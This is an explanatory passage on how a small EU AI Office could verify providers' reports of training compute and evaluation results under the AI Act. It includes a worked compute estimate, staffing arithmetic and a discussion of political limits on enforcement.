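The Pour Demain letter of November 2026 asks for the capacity to verify what providers report about computing power and evaluation results, which is a harder request. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, note that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, as Uuk reports. Checking evaluation results requires a very different number of staff from checking computing power.

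A small team could check computing power fairly quickly if it had reliable records. Suppose a provider trained a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the training run used 40 per cent of that capacity, the total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

That is just above the systemic-risk threshold. An official could check the number of chips and hours against invoices, electricity use or the data centre's logs. This work resembles an audit, and a few people could do it for every large provider. Hidden training runs would be harder to find, because the official would first have to suspect they existed.

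Evaluation results take far more work to check. If five developers each released three major models a year, and testing each model properly took six people two months, the 15 models would take 15 person-years, or about 40 per cent of the time of a safety staff of 38. If each test took twice as long, only eight people would be left to read risk assessments, follow up incidents and prepare cases. These assumptions are only illustrative, but estimates of the right size for the Office can differ so widely because the answer depends mostly on how many models it tests itself and how thoroughly.

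Touzet advises concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models, which is probably the best use of a small team. A team of 38 could assign seven or eight people to each of five developers, enough to follow a company's models closely from one release to the next, but little more than one person to each of 30 companies.

The drawback is that a smaller developer may have weaker safeguards than the companies with the most capable models, and others may copy its model widely before the Office has looked at it. The Office could reduce that risk by sending every provider standard questions, which costs little, and reserving its testers for the leading developers and any company whose answers raise concerns. The Scientific Panel could also alert the Office to models it had overlooked.

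More staff would not fix every cause of slow enforcement. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, by October 2026 Voss was blaming the Commission's working methods, which he called unsuited to such fast-changing technology. The same edition summarises a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that staff and budget constraints had hampered enforcement. It also found that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical damage. A larger Office could test more models and prepare stronger cases, but the Commission would still have to be willing to impose fines.
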